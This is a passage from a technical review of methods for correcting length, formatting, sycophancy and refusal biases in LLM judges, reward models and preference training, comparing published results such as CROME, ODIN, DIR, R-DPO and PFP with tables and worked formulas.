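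A developer therefore needs to measure people's preferences before writing any counterfactual pairs. If the reward model already favours a feature as often as people do, the pairs can only make the match worse. If it doesn't, the developer could have people label the pairs, so that the feature wins as often as people prefer it. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't test human labelling of the pairs. It would cost more, but 500 pairs with three votes each need only 1,500 judgements.

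A combined correction for length, jargon and vagueness, with 500 pairs for each, reduced skew from 60.1% to 45.2% for length, from 47.5% to just over 23% for jargon, and from about 61% to 38.5% for vagueness. Miscalibration fell almost as much as with separate training, while RewardBench performance dropped by about 0.9%. One model can thus learn several corrections at once, at least for features that it overrates.

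These gains may be smaller on ordinary text. GPT-4o wrote both the training and test pairs, using the same instructions to add each feature, so the reward models may have partly learned to recognise GPT-4o's way of adding jargon. The researchers didn't train a language model with the corrected reward models, so the effect on drift is unknown.

### Separating length from content

Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, studied length bias and trained language models. They took 50,000 pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer and had GPT-4o-mini write two kinds of variant. The first changes a response's length but keeps its meaning, for example by adding filler or cutting repetition. The second keeps the length but worsens the content, for example by removing details. A classifier then checked whether each variant had kept or changed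 the meaning as intended.

Suppose a reward model prefers a long response A to a short response B, but prefers B when A is replaced with A′, which has A's meaning and B's length. Length probably decided the original choice. The researchers counted a pair as length-biased when more than half of such replacements reversed the model's choice, which happened for 47% of the pairs. For these, they added training pairs in which B beats A′, and others in which A beats A″, a version of A with the same length but worse content. This produced 412,286 new pairs.

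Kim, Oh and Lee discarded the original human labels and used a reference reward model's choices instead, so the corrected labels depend on how that model scores content once length is equal.

The table compares their baseline reward model with the same model after full retraining on the new pairs. The first row uses Chatbot Arena pairs in which people preferred a much shorter response. The other rows use parts of RewardBench.

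| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People preferred the shorter response | 24.9% | 49.3% |
| Chat | 71.8% | 49.1% |
| Harder chat | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| Safety | 33.4% | 52.9% |
| Reasoning | 42.0% | 49.5% |

Each question offers two responses, so choosing at random would score 50% on every row. Kim, Oh and Lee describe the new results as more balanced, but these tests don't show that the retrained model learned to choose the better response. It stopped choosing the longer response by default, and its chat score fell from 71.8%.

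The results for the language models are more encouraging. The researchers used PPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model separately with each reward model, then compared its answers with those of Llama 2 7B Chat on AlpacaEval. With the corrected reward model, the average response was 45% shorter and the win rate rose from 28.5% to 32.6%. The length-adjusted win rate nearly doubled, from 19.0% to 37.2%. The unadjusted gain is within the margin of error for 805 prompts, but the adjusted gain is well outside it.

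Shorter answers alone don't explain this, because ODIN, a method that scores length separately from quality, led to even shorter responses but an adjusted win rate of only 12.2%. It is still unclear how training with a reward model whose accuracy was near 50% on every RewardBench category improved a language model's responses. Perhaps the reward model is more accurate on the language model's own responses than on the benchmark's. Testing it on those responses with human labels would settle this, and the experiment should also be repeated with a stronger model.

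Kim, Oh and Lee also tried a lighter form of retraining, LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. With the same pairs, accuracy where people preferred the shorter response stayed at 24.8%. Bharadwaj and colleagues also used LoRA, with far fewer pairs, and cut the skew towards length by 15 points. The two studies used different models and different tests, and a bias may be easier to remove on counterfactual test pairs than on ordinary ones, so a developer should check a corrected reward model on both.

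### Correcting features nobody has listed

The added pairs described so far require a developer to know which feature is causing trouble. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, tried to avoid this requirement by mixing responses across prompts. When the question is about exercise, a response about exercise should beat one about car repair, however attractive the car-repair response looks. A well-formatted response then wins under its own prompt and loses under others, so its formatting predicts the winner less well. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, also found the approach effective.

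The method takes little extra work because it reuses existing text and doesn't require specifying a set of features. But a reward model can get many of these pairs right just by checking the topic. Once it has learned to do that, the pairs do little more to discourage it from preferring lists among on-topic responses.

CROME, a method that Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026) present in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, adds comparisons about quality. It works as follows:

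1. Gemini 2.0 Flash lists the qualities that matter for each prompt, such as accuracy or conciseness.
2. It rewrites a response to improve or worsen one of these qualities. The better version wins the new pair.
3. For neutral pairs, the method places two responses under an unrelated question and labels them a tie.
4. A baseline reward model scores the new pairs, and the researchers keep those on which it is uncertain or wrong.
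5. They train a new reward model on the original and added pairs together.

If Δ is the difference between the scores of the two responses in a neutral pair, the loss for a tie is

−½ × [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

The loss on a tied pair is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they are two points apart. Since neither response answers the unrelated question, the reward model has to ignore their differences in length, format and tone to keep the loss low, including any differences that nobody has identified.

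Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models with the ordinary method, with RRM and with CROME, starting from Gemma 2 9B each time and using the UltraFeedback pairs as training data. Some of the models score each response alone with the Bradley-Terry formula, while others read both responses together.

| Test | Ordinary | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench average, responses read together | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
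| RewardBench average, Bradley-Terry | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Safety, Bradley-Terry | 69.3% | 73.1% | 84.1% |
| Harder chat, Bradley-Terry | 58.9% | 69.2% | 65.8% |
| Correct response at least 100 tokens shorter | 63.5% | 67.7% | 83.2% |
| RewardBench 2 average | 58.0% | 62.0% | 63.6% |
| RewardBench 2 mathematics | 63.9% | 66.1% | 61.8% |
| RewardBench 2 precise instructions | 33.8% | 37.5% | 31.9% |

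CROME had the best averages and did much better when the correct response was shorter. A reward model that always chose the shorter response would score 100% in those cases but do badly elsewhere, whereas CROME's overall scores also rose. Its advantage over RRM remained when RRM had 25% or 50% more data. However, CROME did worse than the ordinary reward model on mathematics and precise instructions in RewardBench 2. It also did badly when code was appended to the text, one of 23 tests that alter the text without changing its meaning.

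The researchers then used each reward model to label a Gemma 2 9B model's own responses and trained that model on them with DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-adjusted win rate was 52.4% with the ordinary reward model, 56.2% with RRM and 59.9% with CROME. Unadjusted win rates were all between 77% and 80%. Compared with the ordinary reward model, responses were 4% shorter with CROME and 6% longer with RRM. A reward model can therefore do far better on a test of length bias and still produce a language model that writes at nearly the same length.

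CROME replaces a list of unwanted features with a list of wanted ones, which Gemini writes. If Gemini gives detail more weight than people do, training on the added pairs will make the reward model overvalue detail too, and the neutral pairs won't prevent this. Using Gemma 3 27B instead of Gemini lowered the RewardBench average from 87.8% to 85.2%, still above RRM. Having people check the lists for a sample of prompts would be an easy precaution.

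The neutral pairs could also weaken preferences that people really have. They train the reward model to ignore format when neither response answers the question, which is reasonable, but the model may then also ignore format when the responses do answer it. Srivastava and colleagues measured accuracy on benchmarks, not agreement with people on counterfactual pairs, so their results don't show whether the reward model still gives lists as much weight as people do.

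The table brings together the main results, with RM for a reward model and LM for a trained language model.

| Method | Feature targeted | What the developer must know first | Measured gain | Measured harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing 1,000 labels (Movva and colleagues) | Dislike of refusals | Which refusals are right | Safety accuracy 8.9% to 46.2% (RM) | None beyond the margin of error |
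| Reversing 30,000 labels (Xiao and Aranguri) | Compliance with harmful requests | Examples of the unwanted behaviour | Harmful responses down 78% (LM) | GSM8K 72.5% to about 68%; more refusals of safe prompts |
| Deleting pairs (Xiao and Aranguri; *Eliminating Inductive Bias*) | Harmful compliance; formatting | Which pairs carry the bias | Harmful responses down 63% (LM); formatting bias partly removed (RM) | Substantially lower RewardBench score in the formatting test |
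| Balancing by length (*Reward Bias Substitution*) | Length | Whether longer responses are better for other reasons | Weaker link between reward and length (RM) | Lower accuracy; failures more than doubled where people prefer longer responses |
| Counterfactual pairs (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | Five features of style and content | How often people prefer each feature | Miscalibration 39.4% to 32.5% (RM) | Possible rises for structure and sycophancy, within the margin of error |
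| Length and content pairs (Kim, Oh and Lee) | Length | How to change length without changing meaning | Length-adjusted win rate 19.0% to 37.2% (LM) | RewardBench chat 71.8% to 49.1% (RM) |
| Mixing responses across prompts (*RRM*) | Any feature unrelated to the prompt | No particular feature | RewardBench 81.2% to 82.5% (RM); length-adjusted win rate 52.4% to 56.2% (LM) | Responses 6% longer (LM) |
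| CROME (Srivastava and colleagues) | Any feature that shouldn't affect quality | What makes a good answer to each prompt | RewardBench 81.2% to 87.8% (RM); length-adjusted win rate 52.4% to 59.9% (LM) | About two points lower on mathematics and precise instructions in RewardBench 2 (RM) |

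## Correcting the judge, the reward model or the training step

A developer who can't tell which labels are wrong, or can't change them, can correct another stage. They can prompt the judge differently before it labels anything, change how a reward model learns from the labels, or change how training uses the reward model's scores.

### Prompting the judge differently

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, compared ways of reducing bias in five judges released in 2024 and 2025. The main results cover four changes to a plain request for a verdict:

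- **Swap:** the judge reads each pair in both orders, and conflicting verdicts count as a tie.
- **Rubric:** the judge scores both responses on five qualities, such as accuracy and clarity.
- **Step by step:** the judge writes out an analysis before choosing.
- **Combined:** the judge does all of these.

The table shows how often three of the prompts gave the correct verdict on two tests. The first uses 400 ordinary comparisons from MT-Bench and counts the verdict that people gave as correct. The second uses 200 of the 419 pairs in LLMBar, where one response is clearly better but the other has some superficial appeal.

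| Judge | MT-Bench, plain | Step by step | Combined | LLMBar, plain | Step by step | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 76.4% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% |

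The combined prompt did best on MT-Bench, where its gains for Claude and Gemini Flash are too large to be due to chance. On LLMBar, it made three of the five judges worse. Ties probably explain much of the difference. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, while four of the judges called only 3 or 4% ties with the plain prompt. Reading each pair in both orders produces more ties, which helps when people see little difference between the responses. On LLMBar, a tie is always wrong, and swapping the order alone lowered every judge's score. A developer labelling training data can drop the tied pairs, so swapping leaves them with less data but adds no wrong labels.

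Higher agreement with people doesn't mean less bias, however, so a developer who checks only overall agreement can miss a bias that has grown. Soumik also gave the judges pairs with the same content in formatted text and in plain prose, and scored each judge as the share of verdicts for formatting minus the share for prose. Claude scored 0.68 with the plain prompt and 0.49 with the step-by-step prompt, but 0.73 with the combined prompt, which had raised its agreement with people by 11.5 points. The combined prompt also shifted four of the five judges toward padded responses, with GPT-4o's score rising from −0.04 to 0.28. Each padding score comes from only 50 pairs, so the smaller changes may be chance.

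Soumik recommends removing formatting before judging, or telling the judge to ignore it, but tested neither. The evidence that people don't share the judges' preference for formatting is weak. Two annotators, one of them the researcher, chose the formatted version in 57% of 60 judgements and agreed with each other on barely half the pairs. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' larger test, people chose the more structured version about 90% of the time. Removing all formatting could therefore stop the judge's scores from reflecting a real human preference.

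Asking the judge for step-by-step analysis is the safest default because it never lowered agreement in these tests, but the judge still needs to be tested on each feature.

### Giving length its own score

An ordinary reward model gives a single score, which has to account for everything that influenced the labels. *ODIN* (2024) splits this into a quality score q and a length score m. Training fits the sum q + m to the labels with the Bradley-Terry formula, and adds a loss that pushes the influence of length into m:

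|corr(q, length)| − corr(m, length).

Here corr is the Pearson correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when m has a correlation of 1 with length and q has a correlation of 0 with length. The developer then discards m and trains the language model on q alone.

Suppose a long response gets q = 0.3 and m = 0.9, while a short one gets q = 0.6 and m = 0.2. The sums are 1.2 and 0.8, so the reward model correctly predicts that annotators tend to choose the long response. When m is removed, the short response scores higher, 0.6 to 0.3, so training favours it.

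*ODIN* tests its method by training many models with different settings and comparing the best results at each response length. Models trained with the method did better at a given length than models trained with an ordinary reward model, even when the ordinary runs also used a length penalty or a cap on scores. A stronger KL penalty also kept responses short, but it kept the model closer to its starting point and lowered its win score.

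The method can miss some of a score's dependence on length because correlation measures only linear relationships. If responses of 100, 200 and 300 words score 1, 0 and 1, the correlation is zero even though the score depends entirely on length. The method can also undervalue completeness. If complete answers really do tend to be longer, a quality score that is uncorrelated with length must give completeness too little weight. This may partly explain why, in Kim, Oh and Lee's later comparison, the method shortened responses but also lowered the length-adjusted win rate.

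### Comparing models at equal length

Training dozens of models to compare them at each length is expensive. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, the length-adjusted figure quoted in earlier sections, is a cheaper alternative that *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced. A judge compares the model's answers with a baseline model's answers to the same prompts. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, a logistic regression then predicts the judge's choices from the model, the instruction and the difference in length. In simplified form,

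P(judge chooses the model's answer) = σ(model effect + instruction effect + length effect).

The controlled win rate is the average predicted win rate over the instructions with the length effect set to zero. If the first two terms add up to −1 and the model's extra length adds 0.8, the judge is predicted to choose the model's answer 45% of the time. At equal length, the prediction falls to 27%.

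This adjustment raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval's leaderboard and Chatbot Arena's from 0.93 to 0.98. But it leaves the judge's other biases in place, so a model could still raise its score by using more bold text. It can also take away credit for useful content that needs more words.

### Removing information about a feature

DIR, the method in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, published at ICLR 2026, replaces correlation with mutual information. The mutual information between two quantities is zero only when knowing one gives no clue about the other, whatever the shape of the relationship. If b records which response in a pair is longer, the aim is to maximise

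I(predicted preference; prompt and responses) − λ × I(predicted preference; b).

The first term rewards predictions that depend on the text, and the second penalises predictions that reveal b. λ sets the balance between them.

Neither term is practical to compute exactly, so the researchers use approximations. The first becomes the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. For the second, they train a small classifier to guess b from h, the difference between the reward model's internal representations of the two responses. The reward model then trains to minimise

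Bradley-Terry loss + λ × average over i of [log q(bᵢ | hᵢ) − average over j of log q(bⱼ | hᵢ)],

where q is the probability that the classifier gives to a value of b. The bracket measures how much better the classifier fits a pair's own b than the values of b from the rest of the batch. Suppose the preferred response is longer in half the pairs, and the classifier always gives 90% to the right answer. The bracket is then −0.11 − (−1.20), or about 1.1. If h carries no information about length, the classifier can only answer 50% every time, and the bracket is zero. The classifier and the reward model take turns training, so the classifier keeps looking for whatever traces of length remain. The paper prints the bracketed term with a minus sign in front, which would reward the model for encoding length, but its text makes clear that the aim is the opposite.

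The researchers tested DIR on length bias in the Skywork data and on two biases they introduced themselves. For sycophancy, they added "Yes, you are right." to the start of one response in 40% of the pairs, choosing the preferred response 70% of the time. For format, they added a few pairs in which the preferred response was always the one with bold text or a list.

| Test | Ordinary reward model | DIR |
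|---|---|---|
| Correlation between score and length | 0.533 | 0.468 |
| Accuracy when the planted phrase opens the worse response | 82.6% | 88.6% |
| Bold version wins | 89.0% | 51.2% |
| List version wins | 92.5% | 52.0% |

The length result is modest, since scores still rise clearly with length, but the effect on a trained model was larger. After PPO training of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the length-controlled win rate was 19.7% with DIR, versus 13.2% with a public Skywork reward model. Responses on another benchmark averaged 679 tokens, down from 754 for the original baseline. Average accuracy on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning also rose, from 62.8% before PPO to 66.2%, but about three quarters of that gain came from one trivia benchmark.

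The sycophancy test used one fixed phrase, which is much easier to detect than the many ways a response can defer to a user. It also didn't check whether the reward model favours agreement with false claims. InfoRM, a method that compresses the reward model's internal representation without targeting any feature, reached 87.2% on the same test, so a large part of the improvement didn't depend on targeting the bias.

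The format results are the clearest, because the researchers knew that the planted preference was wrong. Deleting the planted pairs brought the win rates as close to 50% as DIR did, at 49.0% and 52.5%, although the paper's text describes this as only a partial fix. DIR's advantage was on RewardBench, where it beat the reward model trained without those pairs in all four categories.

But 50% is the wrong target for a feature that people prefer, and DIR has no setting that targets the human rate. A developer could try lower values of λ until the reward model's rate matched people's, but the researchers didn't test this.

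The researchers did test higher values of λ. RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, has hard pairs in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style and easy pairs in which the right answer does. Raising λ from 1 to 10 increased accuracy on the hard pairs from 47.9% to 64.4% and lowered it on the easy pairs from 88.9% to 74.9%. The reward model was relying less on style, which had reduced its accuracy on the hard pairs and increased it on the easy ones. But RewardBench accuracy fell substantially at λ = 10, so the researchers kept λ at 1.

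Correcting two features at once weakened each correction. When DIR targeted length as well as sycophancy, accuracy on the planted phrase was 84.4%, so less than a third of the gain remained. When the phrase was in 80% of the training pairs, most of the gain remained. A developer who adds a second target needs to retest the first.

### Charging for length during training

Instead of retraining the reward model, a developer can subtract a charge for length from its scores:

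r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − α × |y|,

where x is the prompt and |y| is the length of response y. With α at 0.001 per token, 100 extra tokens cost 0.1 points. This looks small, but in the exact solution with β at 0.1, it multiplies the odds of the longer response by exp(−1), or 0.37.

DPO has no separate score to subtract from. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore put the charge into the training objective and repeated the DPO derivation. The ideal model becomes proportional to

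π₀(y) × exp((r(y) − α|y|) / β).

Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β × log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + α|y| + a term that depends only on the prompt.

With w the preferred response and l the other, substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the R-DPO loss:

−log σ(β × log(π(w) / π₀(w)) − β × log(π(l) / π₀(l)) + α|w| − α|l|).

Despite its plus sign, the α|w| term discourages length, because it makes R-DPO give more weight to pairs in which the shorter response won. At the start of training, the two log ratios are zero. If the preferred response is 50 tokens longer and α is 0.01, the length terms alone predict the label with probability σ(0.5), or 62%. This leaves less for the model to learn from the pair, so the pair's weight in the first training step is 0.38, compared with 0.5 in ordinary DPO. If the preferred response is 50 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.62.

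Park and colleagues tested R-DPO on dialogue and summarisation with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. In the dialogue data, preferred responses were only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 80 tokens against 76. Ordinary DPO still produced responses about twice as long as those in the data, while R-DPO's responses stayed much closer in length to the starting model's.

R-DPO didn't significantly change the win rate compared with ordinary DPO at the same β, but it did better when the models had similar response lengths. Ordinary DPO needed a high β to keep responses short, and the high β also limited what the model learned. R-DPO reached the same length with a lower β, and its win rate was close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summarisation, with GPT-4 as the judge. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a later method that changes how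 the loss counts each response's probability, and reports responses 10 to 40% shorter.

The length penalty and R-DPO both had less effect in online training. Kim and colleagues added each to four rounds of Iterative DPO, where responses had grown to 1,709 characters. The length penalty reduced this only to 1,689, and R-DPO to 1,613. Kim and colleagues applied the penalty when labelling the pairs. At that stage it changes a label only if it reverses the order of the two scores, so most labels may have stayed the same. They also chose α after a single round, from three values for the penalty and two for R-DPO, so a broader search might have worked better.

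R-DPO's derivation also works for other features, so the length term α|y| could be replaced with a penalty on each bullet point or emoji. But a fixed penalty would discourage lists as much in recipes, where they are useful, as in condolence letters.

### Assigning features to each prompt

PFP, the method whose drift results appeared earlier, tries to vary the features by prompt while keeping their overall shares steady. It starts from the features that GPT-4o assigned to 10,000 labelled pairs, with one feature in each of five domains. Kim and colleagues then proceed as follows:

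1. They train five small classifiers, one per domain, to predict the feature from the prompt alone.
2. The classifiers give each of 5,000 new prompts a probability for every feature.
3. The Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm adjusts these probabilities so that the average for each feature matches its share in the labelled data.
4. For each prompt, they draw one feature per domain from the adjusted probabilities.
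5. GPT-4o turns the five features into a system prompt, and does so twice to produce two versions. For "format", "formal", "accuracy", "basic" and "depth", one version describes a formal and precise expert addressing someone with basic knowledge.
6. The model being trained writes one response under each system prompt.
7. The model's own probabilities decide which response wins, as in SPA, and DPO trains the model on the result.

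Steps 2 to 7 repeat for four rounds. In each round, GPT-4o writes the two system prompts at a lower temperature, a setting that controls how much its outputs vary. This should make the two responses more alike and the choice between them harder.

The Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm treats the probabilities as a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each feature. It multiplies each column by the number that gives that feature the right total, which leaves some rows no longer adding up to 100%. It then rescales each row to 100%, which changes the column totals slightly, and repeats both steps until the table hardly changes.

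The invented example below has three prompts and two features, "depth" and "efficiency". The target for depth is 65%, and the figures are the probabilities for depth.

| Prompt | Classifier | After one pass | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| What caused the French Revolution? | 95% | 89% | 87% |
| What are the health benefits of exercise? | 85% | 70% | 67% |
| How many kilometres are there in five miles? | 66% | 44% | 41% |
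| Average | 82% | 68% | 65% |

The classifier's depth column adds up to 2.46, and the target is 3 × 0.65 = 1.95, so the algorithm multiplies the column by 0.79. It multiplies the efficiency column by 1.94. For the question about miles, this gives 0.52 for depth and 0.66 for efficiency. Dividing both by their sum gives 44% for depth. Repeating these steps brings the average for depth down to 65%.

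With two features, the procedure amounts to multiplying every prompt's odds of depth by the same number, here about 0.36, so the ranking of prompts by those odds doesn't change. The algorithm can correct how often the classifier predicts depth, but not errors in that ranking.

In Kim and colleagues' data, the share for depth was 65.5% in the labelled pairs. The classifier's estimate was 82.0%, which the adjustment lowered to 61.4%. This removed most of the error but overshot the labelled share by four points. The adjustment also overshot slightly for the other four features they report.

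The classifiers are a greater concern because they chose the right feature between 50% and 69% of the time on 917 held-out examples. The 69% was for the domain that includes depth, where always answering "depth" would have been right about 65% of the time. That classifier had learned little about which prompts call for depth, and the adjustment can't add that information.

### Did preserving the features help?

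The table shows the results after four rounds. MT-Bench here is a score out of 10 that GPT-4 gives to the model's answers.

| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Average characters | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before preference training | 7.58% | 901 | 6.34 |
| Iterative DPO | 13.13% | 1,709 | 6.53 |
| Iterative DPO with length penalty | 12.19% | 1,689 | 6.60 |
| Iterative DPO with R-DPO | 13.07% | 1,613 | 6.80 |
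| SPA | 14.23% | 2,412 | 6.56 |
| PFP | 15.24% | 1,187 | 6.88 |

PFP had the highest scores and by far the shortest responses of the online methods, but its lead in win rate is small. When Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with three random seeds, PFP averaged 14.61% and SPA 13.15%. They argue that the low variance between runs supports the result. However, the 1.46-point gap has a margin of error of nearly two points, so there may be no real difference.

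PFP's lead also disappeared whenever Kim and colleagues changed the method:

| Version of PFP | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 15.24% |
| Random features | 11.58% |
| Classifier without the Sinkhorn adjustment | 12.52% |
| One system prompt per pair | 10.79% |
| Two system prompts at a constant temperature | 12.30% |
| 10,000 Sinkhorn iterations instead of 100 | 12.25% |
| Temperature rising instead of falling | 11.64% |

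All six altered versions of PFP scored below both SPA and Iterative DPO. Four leave out part of the method, so lower scores are expected. The last two keep every part and change only a setting, yet they scored at least three points lower than the full method. If PFP works because it preserves people's preferences, it is odd that the direction of a temperature schedule matters about as much as whether the features are random.

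The random version's responses averaged 1,211 characters, almost the same as the full method's, so their shortness doesn't depend on giving each prompt the right features. It probably comes from the system prompts themselves, or from the initial model trained with them, whose responses already averaged 1,135 characters.

PFP's best result is on Anthropic-HHH, a set of response pairs with human labels for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Kim and colleagues checked how often the trained model's probability, relative to the initial DPO model's, was higher for the response people had chosen. The average was 73.7% for PFP and 43.7% for SPA. The versions with changed settings scored 68.7% and 62.2%, and PFP also had a large lead on a second dataset. These results are much stronger evidence of a benefit than the win rate, though they measure how the model ranks other people's text, not what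 it writes.

Models from the GPT-4 family also did most of the measuring. GPT-4o extracted the features, wrote the system prompts and labelled the features of the final responses. GPT-4 judged the quality of those responses, and no people compared them. If these models share a bias toward a certain style, PFP could train a model to use that style and then score well because of it.

### Checking a correction

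After any correction, a developer should test every feature again, including those the correction didn't target. Soumik's combined prompt brought Claude's verdicts closer to people's but also made Claude favour padding more, and a corrected reward model can change in the same way. The counterfactual pairs from the original test work well for this retest because people have already labelled them. Each feature's rate should move towards the human rate or stay where it was.

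The developer then trains two copies of the language model, one with the correction and one without, and compares their feature shares on prompts that neither saw in training. Each version needs several runs because PFP's win rate ranged from 14.2% to 15.2% across individual runs. The extractor and the judge should come from a developer whose models had no part in labelling, rewriting or prompting. For PFP, that would rule out the whole GPT-4 family.

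Lastly, people should compare the two models' responses without knowing which is which. About 400 independent choices are enough to estimate a preference near 50% to within five percentage points. The order of the responses should be random. One of Soumik's volunteers picked "Response 1" for all 30 pairs, which would have looked like a consistent view about formatting if the order had not been random.

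If people clearly prefer the uncorrected model's longer answers, the supposed length bias may have been a real preference. People's choices are a less reliable guide to sycophancy and accuracy, so for these the developer also needs experts to check the claims in both models' responses. A correction that makes the answers more accurate can be worth keeping even if people like them slightly less.
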